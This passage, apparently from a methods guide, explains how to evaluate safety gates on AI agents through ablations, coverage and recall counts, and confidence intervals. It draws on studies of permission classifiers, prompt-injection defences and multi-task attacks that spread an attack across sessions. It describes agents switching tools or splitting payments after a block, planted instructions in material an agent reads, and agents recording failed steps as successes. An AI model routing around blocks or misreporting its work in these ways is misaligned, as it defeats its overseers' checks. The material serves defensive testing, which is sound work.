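Auto mode exempts some kinds of action from the classifier because they are usually routine and easy to review afterwards. In the benchmark, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were exempt, so *c* was 64%. Multiplying that by an *r* of 30% gives 19%, the share of unsafe actions that auto mode blocked.

The file-deletion tasks were the extreme case. Most of the agent's actions there never reached the classifier, including 49 of the 84 unsafe ones, so even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 42% of the unsafe actions. Ji and colleagues found that the agent switched tools when the command it expected was missing, and they found no deliberate evasion. A refusal might make an agent switch tools too, in which case a low *c* would also lower *s*.

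When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic gives no figure for how often agents follow the instruction, so *s* for auto mode is unknown.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with the permission checks off. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With auto mode, it safely completed five more service restart tasks and one fewer file deletion task. But the classifier made one justified stop and 13 unjustified ones across all the restart tasks. One justified stop can't directly account for five extra successes, and each request ran only once in each condition, so much of the gain may be chance.

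### Tests that force the attempt, and agents that rarely make one

An evaluator can measure *r* by giving the gate a planted unsafe action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

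This design sets *a* and *c* to 100%, so it can't show how much harm either safeguard would prevent in practice. It does measure how often real people say no, a figure the electricity-grid study lacked. That rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so an approval step that interrupts people often may lower its own *r*. The testers weren't working on their own code, though, and may have been less careful than they would be at work.

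Anthropic also commissioned an on/off test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times per model, each with an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. On average, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the built-in automatic reviewer lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

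Codex's reviewer therefore prevented about 130 successful attacks per thousand attempts, and auto mode prevented fewer than one. Auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent, so its lower figure doesn't make it the worse gate. A tester would have to give both gates the same unsafe actions to compare them.

### Unsafe drafts but no unsafe effects

An unsafe action can also get past the gate and fail later. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a gate that turns each user request into a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action, the records and the amounts that the request covers. The gate hides tools the certificate doesn't cover and checks each call against the certificate. OpenPort, a control system from their earlier work, sits behind the gate and can turn a proposed change into a draft for a person to review.

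They tested the combination with three open-weight models. In 40 of the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, about a fifth, the system accepted a draft that went beyond what the user had asked for. In 24 of those 40, the certificate did not set tight enough limits on things such as the amount. But no trial ended with a completed unsafe effect.

The zero is weak evidence for the new gate. In a separate scripted test of 176 cases, no unsafe effect went through, either with the gate on or with OpenPort alone. A broader measure fell from 100% to zero when the gate was on, but it also counts cases in which the agent could merely see a high-risk tool it didn't need. Zhu and Wang had no matching runs of OpenPort alone with real models, so, as they acknowledge, the gate's own effect is unidentified. If OpenPort already stops every unsafe change, the gate prevents no completed effects, however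 high its *r* is.

The models also finished none of the 108 harmless trials without human review. They produced an acceptable draft in 36, and most of the rest failed because of malformed tool calls. Because the models completed so little, they had few opportunities to do harm.

The 40 drafts could still matter, because no real reviewers took part in the study. If reviewers approved drafts at the same rate as the testers approved dangerous commands in the auto-mode study, about 35 of the 40 would take effect. Reviewing a draft is a different task from answering a permission request, so the number could be much lower.

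### A check that was perfect on prepared cases and harmful in a live shop

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of check on prepared cases and in working agents. It studies the decision model, a small, fast model that picks an agent's next step from a fixed list. This model reads a log of what the agent has done and a description of the current screen or surroundings. The log can be wrong, because the agent may record a click as done when it failed without an error message. If the decision model relies on the log, the agent might buy a shirt without having selected the size. The title refers to turning an unverified claim into a decision in this way.

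The researchers prepared 6,175 cases from 1,235 decision points. Some used real phone screens, and others came from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Within each set of cases, they varied whether the last step had worked, whether it was listed in the log, and whether the log contained a claim of success. When a step had failed but the log contained a claim of success, the four main models still went ahead in 53% to 100% of cases.

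The models' internal activity often contained the information they needed. A simple statistical readout of their middle layers could distinguish failed steps from successful ones, in most settings far better than the models' own choices did. The researchers then copied the internal state from one version of a case into another, one layer at a time. The current screen's influence on the decision appeared by the middle layers, while most of the log's influence appeared in the last ones.

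Their gate, EviGate, vetoes the model's proposal to buy, declare the task finished or move on if that readout indicates that the last step failed. The agent then does something else. EviGate judges whether an action is premature, not whether it is forbidden, so the main outcome is task success. For comparison, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked the decision model, in a second question, whether the last step had worked.

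They then ran full agents on the same tasks and random seeds in every condition. To produce enough failures, they made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop. The phone agent ran in a text simulator, where 40% of first attempts failed. Accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on failed steps and accuracy on successful steps, so guessing scores 50%. All the figures are for the decision model used in the live agents.

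| | Phones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on prepared cases** | | | |
| Second question | 60% | 97% | 52% |
| EviGate | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| **Task success in live runs** | | | |
| No gate | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Second question | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| EviGate, fitted to the prepared cases | not run | 58.2% | 2.5% |
| EviGate, fitted to states like those in the live runs | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
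| Random vetoes | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |

In WebShop, EviGate was essentially perfect on held-out prepared cases. When the researchers fitted it to the prepared cases and put it in a live agent, the gate vetoed 95% of purchases and successes fell from 17 to 5 out of 200. Failed clicks had left such consistent traces in the prepared cases that a simple text classifier also scored perfectly. The live transcripts had a written thought at every step and different sequences of pages. Refitting the gate on 480 states recorded from the same agent on other shopping goals raised successes to 27.

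The chain formula would not have revealed this failure, because it counts only the unwanted effects a gate prevents. A gate that vetoes 95% of purchases prevents nearly all the wrong ones. Testers therefore have to measure both *r* and false alarms on the agent's own actions.

The refitted gate raised the success rate by five points and reduced wrong purchases by much more. The agent made 78 purchases without a gate and 46 with it. Given the success rates, wrong purchases fell from 61 to 19, a drop of 21 percentage points in the share of runs. But after a veto, the agent often wandered around the shop instead of selecting the missing option. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that a detector helps only if the agent has a good next action available.

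In ALFWorld, by contrast, a sham gate that vetoed steps at random raised success from 42.5% to 58.2%, which is 84% of the refitted EviGate's gain. About 80% of the steps that came up for checking had failed, so trying again was usually right. EviGate's remaining lead of three percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 7.5. In WebShop, where a veto was more likely to derail the agent, random vetoes roughly halved success.

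The offline and live rankings agree best in WebShop after the refit, where EviGate beats the second question in both. The second question performs close to guessing on the prepared offline cases and doesn't help in live runs. In ALFWorld, both checks scored at least 97% offline and tied live. On phones, EviGate led by 11 points offline but trailed by 0.8 points live. This reversal is hard to interpret because the offline cases used real screens, while the live runs used a simulator whose failures were easier to spot.

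The live gains were measured on a stress suite. Nobody knows how often such silent failures occur in ordinary use, so the size of the gains there is also unknown. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also retrained the decision model to rely on the evidence instead of the log. The retrained model did well on prepared cases from the domains it had trained on, but they haven't tried it in live agents.

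### Finding the broken link

If an ablation finds little difference between the arms, separate counts for each link can show why. The counts should start from the full tool-call log and the shop's test ledger, because the gate's log omits actions that bypassed the gate.

- For *a*, count the runs in the off arm that contain an unsafe attempt, and note how many of the attempts took effect. If few did, another safeguard is stopping them.
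- For *c*, take every unsafe attempt in the observe-only arm and look for a matching entry in the gate's log.
- For *r*, have someone label the actions that reached the gate, without seeing its verdicts, and work out what share of the unsafe ones it would have stopped. The same labels give the false-alarm rate.
- For *s*, follow each blocked attempt in the on arm to the end of the run, and check the ledger for the same result by any route.

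Zhu and Wang's design includes an observe-only mode, which can collect the verdicts needed for *r*. If *r* is much lower on these actions than on the synthetic suite, the suite's cases probably don't resemble what the agent really does, and the tester can add some of the missed actions to the suite.

Suppose the shop's agent makes an unsafe refund in 50% of stress runs with the layer off and 48% with it on. The gate scores well on prepared cases, but the counts from the runs give a *c* of 0.1, an *r* of 0.8 and an *s* of 0.5, which accounts for the fall of only two points. The main problem is that nine in ten attempts never reach the gate, though the agent also bypasses half of the blocks. A perfect classifier would increase the fall to only 2.5 points, while routing every payment through the existing gate would increase it to 20 points if *r* and *s* stayed the same.

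If *a* is close to zero, the shop needs different tasks. It should also compare the product of the four links with the reduction it measured directly between the arms. A reduction much smaller than the product suggests that a later safeguard was already stopping some of the attempts, or that many runs contained several attempts. A much larger reduction suggests that the layer is also changing what the agent tries to do.

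## How many runs are needed, and when runs are not independent

Each link in the chain is a share that a tester has to estimate from a limited number of runs. With few runs, very different gates can produce the same result. Repeated runs of the same few tasks are not independent, so they help less than the same number of independent runs would.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Hakim and colleagues tested ANNEAL's checks on eight prepared repairs, four of them unsafe, and all eight verdicts were correct. Checks with a true accuracy of only 63% would also get all eight right about once in 40 tries, because 0.63⁸ is about 0.025. The *exact 95% interval* (Clopper–Pearson) therefore runs from 63% to 100%, leaving out only accuracies that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The checks caught all four unsafe repairs, but the interval for that result runs from 40% to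 100%, so checks that miss more than half of all unsafe repairs could have done as well.

The same reasoning applies when a test produces no bad outcomes. No unsafe change took effect in Zhu and Wang's 198 trials of attacks and ambiguous requests. If those trials were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, or about 180 wrongful refunds in 10,000 similar requests to the shop. A tester who sees no bad outcomes in *n* runs can approximate this upper limit as 3.7/*n* if *n* is above about 30.

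Many evaluations use a simpler interval: the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the standard error is zero, so eight out of eight would give an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple interval for large samples.) In their simulations, where the true rate was known, the simple 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

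Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval based on the starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. For eight out of eight, the lower limits are 68% and 66%, respectively. The exact interval is a little wider than it needs to be, which is acceptable when the question is whether a gate is safe.

### How many runs each arm needs

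Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and it works equally well for two arms. For separate runs with a yes-or-no outcome, it reduces to:

runs per arm ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of unsafe effects with the layer off and on. The number 7.85 corresponds to the usual choice of 80% power at the 5% level. With 80% power, the test will detect a real effect of the assumed size four times in five. At the 5% level, a layer that does nothing will appear to have an effect in about one test in 20.

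In each row of this table, the layer prevents half of the unsafe effects:

| Unsafe effects, layer off | Unsafe effects, layer on | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | about 40 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

The top and bottom rows match the stress and routine suites in the shop's refund example. Forty stress runs per arm could show that the gate is useful, but it would take 2,300 routine runs per arm to show the same thing. If the shop ran only 100 routine tasks in each arm, it would expect two unsafe refunds with the layer off and one with it on, and it would have a 13% chance of seeing none in the off arm.

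A routine suite of ordinary size is therefore a poor way to measure prevented harm, though it is much better for measuring delay, task success and false alarms. For example, if the gate wrongly stops nothing in 200 independent routine runs, the shop can be fairly confident that it disrupts fewer than 2% of routine runs in general. To estimate prevented harm, the shop can measure the gate's effect on stress tasks and combine that with how often each kind of attempt occurs in its records of real use.

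The shop can also reduce the number of runs by branching. It runs 2,300 routine tasks once, in observe-only mode, and saves a copy of the conversation and the test environment the first time the gate flags an action in a task. If the gate flags something in 1.5% of tasks, there will be about 35 copies. The shop restores each copy and lets the agent continue with the action refused. This replaces a second set of 2,300 runs with about 35 short ones. Branching is valid only if the layer has no effect before its first intervention, which the shop can check by comparing the observe-only arm with a plain off arm.

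### Comparing the arms task by task

If both arms run the same tasks, the tester can compare the two results for each task instead of comparing two overall rates. Suppose the shop runs 200 stress tasks once in each arm:

| | Safe, layer on | Unsafe, layer on |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe, layer off** | 151 | 4 |
| **Unsafe, layer off** | 15 | 30 |

Of 200 tasks, the agent did something unsafe in 45 with the layer off and 34 with it on, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The 181 tasks with the same result in both arms don't help decide whether the layer made things better or worse. Of the other 19, 15 were unsafe only with the layer off and 4 only with it on. If the layer had no effect, each of these 19 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.02. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

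If the shop ignored the pairing and treated the arms as two unrelated groups of 200, the same totals would give a *p*-value of about 0.17. Pairing helps because some tasks are dangerous whether the layer is on or off, and comparing each task with itself removes that variation between tasks. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. For example, if the scores in the two arms have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

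The size of the effect is still uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the 5.5-point difference runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the layer could be barely worth having or very useful. Four tasks went wrong only with the layer on. This may be chance, or the gate's refusal may have led the agent to split a payment. Rerunning those tasks several times in each arm would help distinguish between these explanations.

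A shared seed, which fixes the random numbers that the software draws, adds little to this. It can keep the two runs of a task identical only until the gate's first refusal, and even before that, hosted models don't always reproduce their output exactly.

The environment can also start to differ between the arms. Suppose the shop's simulator uses a single list of random numbers to make one tool call in ten fail. If a refusal leads the agent to look up the order once more, every later call uses a number one place further down the list than it otherwise would. A payment that failed in the off arm may then succeed in the on arm for a reason unrelated to the gate. The shop can prevent this by tying each fault to a particular order and tool instead of to the running count of calls. Pairing by task remains valid even if the seeds stop matching, because both arms started from the same request and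 records.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeating a task averages out the model's random choices, but it doesn't add new tasks. Miller works through an example with 198 questions and assumed but plausible variances. With one answer per question, the smallest difference between two models that the evaluation can reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would only lower it to 6.6 points. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of answers as asking 198 questions ten times, but would lower it to 4.2 points.

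The loss from repetition depends on how similar the repeats are. If each task has *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ (the Greek letter rho), then:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 means they always have the same outcome. Suppose the shop runs 20 tasks ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5. Its 200 runs carry about as much information as 36 independent runs (200/5.5). Running each task 100 times would produce 2,000 runs, but they would still carry less information than 40 independent runs.

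If none of the 200 runs ends badly, the upper limit on the true rate of bad outcomes is nearly 10%, rather than the 1.8% it would be if the runs were independent. The shop can't estimate the correlation from these runs because they all have the same outcome, so it would need a figure from earlier tests.

When outcomes do vary, the simplest remedy is to reduce each task to one number. For each of the 20 tasks, the shop can subtract the unsafe share of the ten on-arm runs from the unsafe share of the ten off-arm runs, then analyse the 20 differences. The loss from repetition may be smaller for these differences than for the raw rates, because the subtraction removes whatever makes a task dangerous in both arms.

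In their main tests on the GAP benchmark, Cartagena and Teixeira treated the three runs of each configuration as independent. As a check, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 differences between prompts that had passed their strictest test, 13 remained significant across the repeats, and the other three were the smallest.

Different tasks can also be near-copies of each other. Ten refund requests that the shop generates from one template, with new names and amounts, may all succeed or fail together. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was about three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages.

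*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on maths problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score varied between random draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent were no wider with ten templates, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

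The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A tester can't assume that either figure applies to other tasks, so they have to measure how similar the outcomes of related tasks are.

One standard correction, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly redraws whole groups of related tasks from the results and measures how much the score varies. It needs many groups. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and 0% with one. It worked much better to take the correlation from separate earlier results and use it to widen the ordinary interval, which gave coverage of 93% to 98% for simple accuracy scores. The shop could do this with records from a previous ablation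 if they cover the same outcome, since a correlation for maths scores would be no use for unsafe refunds.

Seeds can be near-copies as well. Hakim and colleagues ran ANNEAL's recurring-fault tests with three seeds, but they injected the faults on a fixed schedule, and ANNEAL's failure counts were identical each time. They report that ANNEAL reduced repeat failures on later tasks by 83 points compared with the strongest baseline, with a *p*-value below 0.001 from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of matched results from the three seeds. If they resampled whole seeds, drawing 10,000 resamples adds very little evidence. When all three pairs differ in the same direction, every resample does too, whereas a two-sided sign test on three pairs can't give a *p*-value below 0.25. The repair probably does work, because the corrected procedure no longer triggers the fault, and that is a better reason to believe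 the result than the *p*-value.

### When one task changes the next

ANNEAL's live governance test shows how carry-over between tasks can make one result look like six. All six tasks trigger the same fault, an outdated login field in the tool that places orders. With the full checks on, the system referred its proposed repair to a person every time and recovered none of the tasks. With governance off, it installed the repair during the first task, kept it for the other five, and recovered all six.

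If the six tasks were independent, six results in the same direction would be just enough for significance. The chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, compared with about 0.06 for five tosses. But the six tasks share one family of repairs. In the off arm, the first repair fixed the procedure that the other five tasks relied on, so their successes followed from the first. In the on arm, the checks evaluated essentially the same proposal six times.

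The test is therefore closer to one pair of results than to six, and a single pair gives a *p*-value of 1. It still shows that the checks can hold back this repair and that the system will install it without them, but it gives almost no evidence about how the checks would treat a different repair.

Resetting the agent after every task would restore independence, but it would also remove the lasting repairs that ANNEAL is designed to make. It is better to treat the whole sequence of tasks as one unit, and to start each sequence with a fresh agent and a fault unrelated to those in the other sequences. If six such sequences all showed a difference in the same direction, the *p*-value would be 0.03.

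A human reviewer's decisions within a session are not independent either. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If a human reviewer is part of the layer, the reviewer's session is a safer unit of analysis than each decision.

### A governance ablation with four runs

*ADEMA* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a system in which several model-based agents work together on long writing and programming tasks. Its "dynamic governance" replaces an agent whose contributions remain weak, so it manages work quality instead of blocking unsafe actions. Zhou and Chan tested it in two runs with replacement disabled and two with it enabled.

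All four runs produced valid output. The governed runs scored slightly higher on final quality (8.40 compared with 8.36) and cost 16% less, but averaged half a point lower on a measure of delivery, at 93.5%. However, one of the two governed runs never activated the mechanism for replacing agents, while the other used it three times. In practice, the comparison was between one run with replacements and three without.

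No result from this design could have been statistically significant. There are six ways to split four runs into a governed pair and an ungoverned pair, so even if both governed runs had beaten both of the others, chance alone would produce that outcome one time in six.

The quality score recovered after each of the three replacements, but it might have recovered anyway, because the mechanism activates when an agent has been doing badly and bad spells often end without intervention. An observe-only arm, in which the system logs when it would have replaced an agent but leaves it in place, would show how often the score recovers without a replacement.

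Zhou and Chan call the result "small but directionally favorable" and say it doesn't show that the mechanism is necessary. They do take it as support for the idea that governance shapes the course of a run, but governance had an effect in only one run, which is weak evidence for that idea.

They are less cautious about their main result, which also depends on a single run. They ran five versions of the system 12 times each, and 59 of the 60 runs produced valid output. The one failure was in the version that couldn't save its progress and resume after an interruption, and they conclude that this function is critical for completing interrupted work. If a single failure were equally likely in any of the 60 runs, it would occur in that version 20% of the time.

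The failure occurred in a scenario that tests interruptions, where the missing function should matter most. The version without the function ran that scenario three times, so a failure in a random run would have a 5% chance of landing there. This is more persuasive, but only if the researchers had predicted it. Also, the other two runs of that scenario finished even though the function was missing.

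### Showing that a layer makes no difference

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the layer has no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. When Hakim and colleagues removed two of ANNEAL's checks on routine tasks, average success did not change. They had run 150 tasks with the full system, counting repeats, but those tasks produced only about 11 repairs for the checks to review, and the checks accepted all of them. Even if the 11 repairs were independent, the checks' true rejection rate could be as high as 28%.

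An *equivalence test* can provide positive evidence that any effect is small. Before the runs, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. After the runs, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the test supports equivalence at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

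Suppose the shop will tolerate a change of up to 3 points in task success. It runs 100 routine tasks with the governance layer on and again with it off. Three tasks succeed only with the layer off, and three only with it on. The difference is zero, but the approximate 90% interval is −4 to +4 points, so the shop can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points. It then runs 1,000 tasks, of which 30 succeed only with the layer off and 25 only with it on. Success is half a point lower with the layer on, and the interval is −1.7 to +0.7 points. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger test shows that the change is within the shop's tolerance. If the shop is only worried about a loss, it can check just the lower end of the interval.

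The same approach shows that the GAP benchmark's comparison of attempts can't rule out a 10-point difference between the Unmonitored and Enforce modes. The observed difference was 4.5 points, but a 90% interval around it would extend past 10, even before allowing for the repeated runs.

The margin has to suit the outcome. A margin of 3 points may be sensible for task success, but it is too wide for unsafe refunds that occur in 2% of routine runs. A layer that prevented all of them would lower the rate by only 2 points, so it would pass as equivalent to no layer. With a margin of half a point, the shop would need more than 13,000 separate runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. If it can't do that many, it can publish its interval and leave the question open.

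## Why one ablation is not enough, and how to report it

Suppose the shop's refund agent makes 100 unsafe attempts on a stress suite, and both the approval rule (gate A) and the fraud classifier (gate B) check every one. Each gate catches 80 attempts, of which the other gate also catches 75 and misses five. Together they stop 85 and miss 15.

If the tester removes only A, B still stops 80, so five more unsafe refunds go through. Removing only B gives the same result. A team could easily conclude that each gate prevents five unsafe refunds and the pair prevents ten, then remove both to save money. All 100 unsafe refunds would go through, 85 more than before. Both ablations were accurate, but each hid most of the removed gate's effect because the remaining gate stopped most of the same refunds.

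### Four ways to measure a gate's contribution

The tester in this example used a *leave-one-out* design, which starts from the full layer and removes one gate at a time. An *add-one-in* design starts from the bare agent and adds one gate at a time. A *full factorial* design runs every combination of gates. The *Shapley average*, from game theory, divides the total effect among the gates using the factorial results.

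| Method | What it answers | Result for A or B | Configurations for *n* gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What would we lose by removing this gate and keeping the rest? | 5 | *n* + 1 |
| Add-one-in | What would this gate do by itself? | 80 | *n* + 1 |
| Full factorial | How do the gates combine? | 0, 80, 80 and 85 for the four combinations | 2ⁿ |
| Shapley average | How much of the total should we credit to this gate? | 42.5 | 2ⁿ |

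Leave-one-out, which removes one protection at a time, is the usual design. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026, *Deletion Is Not Substitution*) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and found that the developers of 16 had measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating parts. Mylonas and colleagues also used leave-one-out in the electricity-grid study. It suits a team that wants to drop one gate and keep the others, but its results can't justify dropping two.

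Add-one-in is more useful for deciding which gate to build first. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes adding two families of defences to an unprotected system, first separately and then together. The combined version had two extra controls, so its results can't show how the two families interact.

To calculate the Shapley average, the tester considers every order in which the gates could be added and credits each gate with the extra refunds it stops when added. A gets 80 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, which averages 42.5. B gets the same, and the two shares add up to 85. This is a reasonable way to divide credit or a budget, but it doesn't predict the effect of adding or removing one gate, which is 80 if the other gate is absent and 5 if it is present.

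A component's average effect can also hide that it helps in some combinations and does harm in others. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as planning and tool use. By the Shapley method, which averages each component's contribution across combinations, tool use accounted for 70% of the total value and planning had a negative share. But some components that did harm by themselves helped in particular combinations, so a tester who kept only the components that worked alone could miss the best combination.

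Each optional guardrail doubles the number of possible configurations. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers, which allow up to 1,024 combinations. A tester can run a carefully chosen fraction of them instead. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that used eight of the 16 combinations. This design keeps the average effect of each component separate from the effects of pairs. But it mixes the pair effects with each other, so a tester who found an overlap could not tell whether it was between the first two components or the last two. The researchers also tested the combination they expected to work best, which was not among the eight.

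An observe-only arm can need even fewer runs. If both of the shop's gates record a verdict on every attempted refund, one set of runs shows which attempts each gate would have caught, and the tester can calculate all four totals from the log. The calculation doesn't account for what the agent does after a refusal. It also fails if one gate normally receives only the refunds that the other lets through. The shop should therefore use live runs to confirm the total for the combination it plans to use.

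### A factorial test with three groups of checks

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, ran a full factorial on an oversight layer for systems of one or more agents. The layer has three groups of checks:

- Local checks use a language model to look for planted instructions and for tool calls the user didn't ask for.
- Structural checks are fixed rules about which agents may contact each other, in what format and with which capabilities.
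- Semantic checks use a language model to compare messages with a written description of each agent's role.

They tested all eight combinations on 6,615 attack cases from six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of cases with no checks and in 4.8% with all three groups of checks, a fall of 22.3 percentage points. The table gives each group's contribution to that fall. The Shapley column is calculated from the published rates.

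| Checks | Added alone | Removed from the full layer | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 19.3 | 17.2 | 18 |
| Semantic | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Structural | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The local checks, for example, prevent 19.3 points when added first, 18.7 when added after the structural checks, 16.6 after the semantic checks and 17.2 after both. The three groups can be added in six orders. The local checks come first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other groups. Their average over the six orders is therefore (2 × 19.3 + 18.7 + 16.6 + 2 × 17.2) / 6, or about 18 points.

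Some masking occurs here, since the semantic checks have almost twice as much effect alone as in the full layer. But the mix of attacks affects the division of credit more than the choice of method does. One benchmark, OverThink, supplied 2,324 of the attacks. It plants puzzles in retrieved documents to make the agent waste effort, and an attack succeeds if the agent at least doubles its reasoning. Kachuee and colleagues set no semantic rules for this benchmark, so the semantic checks could not contribute on about a third of the cases. Without OverThink, the Shapley averages would be about 9 points for the local checks and 6 for the semantic checks, and the ratio between them would fall from more than four to one to about three to two.

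The structural checks contributed almost nothing in either calculation. Kachuee and colleagues explain that many attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so these checks had little to catch. The checks also add little overhead, and an application with strict rules about who may contact whom could still need them.

The whole comparison with GPT-5.6-Terra covered ten defences or baselines and cost about $4,100, or about $410 per configuration. At that rate, a full factorial for ten gates would cost about $420,000.

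### Modules that work only together

Leave-one-out understates the effect of gates that overlap, but it overstates the effect of parts that depend on each other. In *Safety Does Not Compose* (August 2026), Wu, Jia and colleagues give an example from agents that work through long series of tasks without supervision. Most safeguards judge each task in isolation, so an attacker can spread an attack over several tasks. Their system, LoopHarness, surrounds a per-task layer with five modules that keep records from one task to the next.

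The researchers built a separate attack to test each module. They ran each attack 200 times, in series of ten tasks, with the full system and again with one module removed.

| Module removed | Attack aimed at it | Success with full system | Success without module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake check | Rejected work returns with an authorisation that predates the rejection | 0% | 97.5% |
| Memory guard | Someone alters a stored record after a crash | 0% | 96.0% |
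| Arbiter | The reported outcome contradicts what the tools did | 0% | 97.5% |
| Risk record | The attacker waits for a while after a warning sign | 0% | 97.0% |
| Governor | A finished task returns and runs again | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Removing any of the first four modules affected only the attack aimed at it. Removing the governor also raised the success rate of the waiting attack from zero to 97.0%, which Wu and colleagues had not predicted. The risk record stores the warning sign and the governor acts on it, so the attack succeeds if either is missing. Leave-one-out results therefore count the same prevented attacks toward both modules. An add-one-in test would probably show no effect from either module on its own. Wu and colleagues tested a version with a fading risk record and no governor, and it stopped none of these attacks.

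A tester can look for both problems by adding the leave-one-out losses and comparing the sum with the loss from removing everything. In the two-gate example, the sum is 10 and the total loss is 85, so the gates overlap heavily. For MAS-Guard, the sum is 20.4 points and the total is 22.3, which suggests a small overlap. For LoopHarness, across all five attacks, the sum is about 116 points and the total is 97.5, which suggests dependence. A matching sum doesn't prove the parts are independent, because overlap in one place can cancel dependence in another.

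With only the per-task layer, 97.6% of these attacks succeeded, the same as with no defence. In the shop, a supervisor might reject a $240 refund on Monday, and the request might return on Wednesday with an approval dated the previous Friday. A per-action gate that checks the amount and the approval would let the request through, because it has no record of Monday's rejection. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if all the information available to a per-task monitor is equally likely in an attack and in honest work, the monitor must raise alarms equally often in both, however capable it is.

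The record also has to last. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave an early warning sign a risk score of 0.8 and blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. In one version, the score shrank by 30% after each task, to 0.56 after one task, which still blocked the attack, and 0.39 after two, when 97.0% of attacks succeeded. A version that never reduced the score blocked the attack after one, two and four tasks. But it had no safe way to clear a warning, and when an attacker tried only to trigger one, the agent never completed a full series of tasks.

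The rises of about 97 points are a poor measure of how much danger the modules remove in practice. The final action in each attack was an ordinary benchmark task, and it counted as an attack only because of the records around it. Without the relevant module, the agent completed the task, as it did in about 97% of honest runs. Wu and colleagues also tested attacks that left evidence within a single task. With only the per-task layer, 6.2% of these attacks succeeded in series of ten tasks, compared with none for the full system. The study used one random seed and one set of models throughout.

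### The same layer with different agents

Kachuee and colleagues compared the complete MAS-Guard layer with no guardrails for three agent models. The column without OverThink is calculated from their results for the other five benchmarks.

| | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no guardrail | 27.1% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| Attack success, MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
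| Fall, in points | 22.3 | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Fall without OverThink, in points | 16 | 21 | 34 |
| Harmless-task score, no guardrail | 50.0% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
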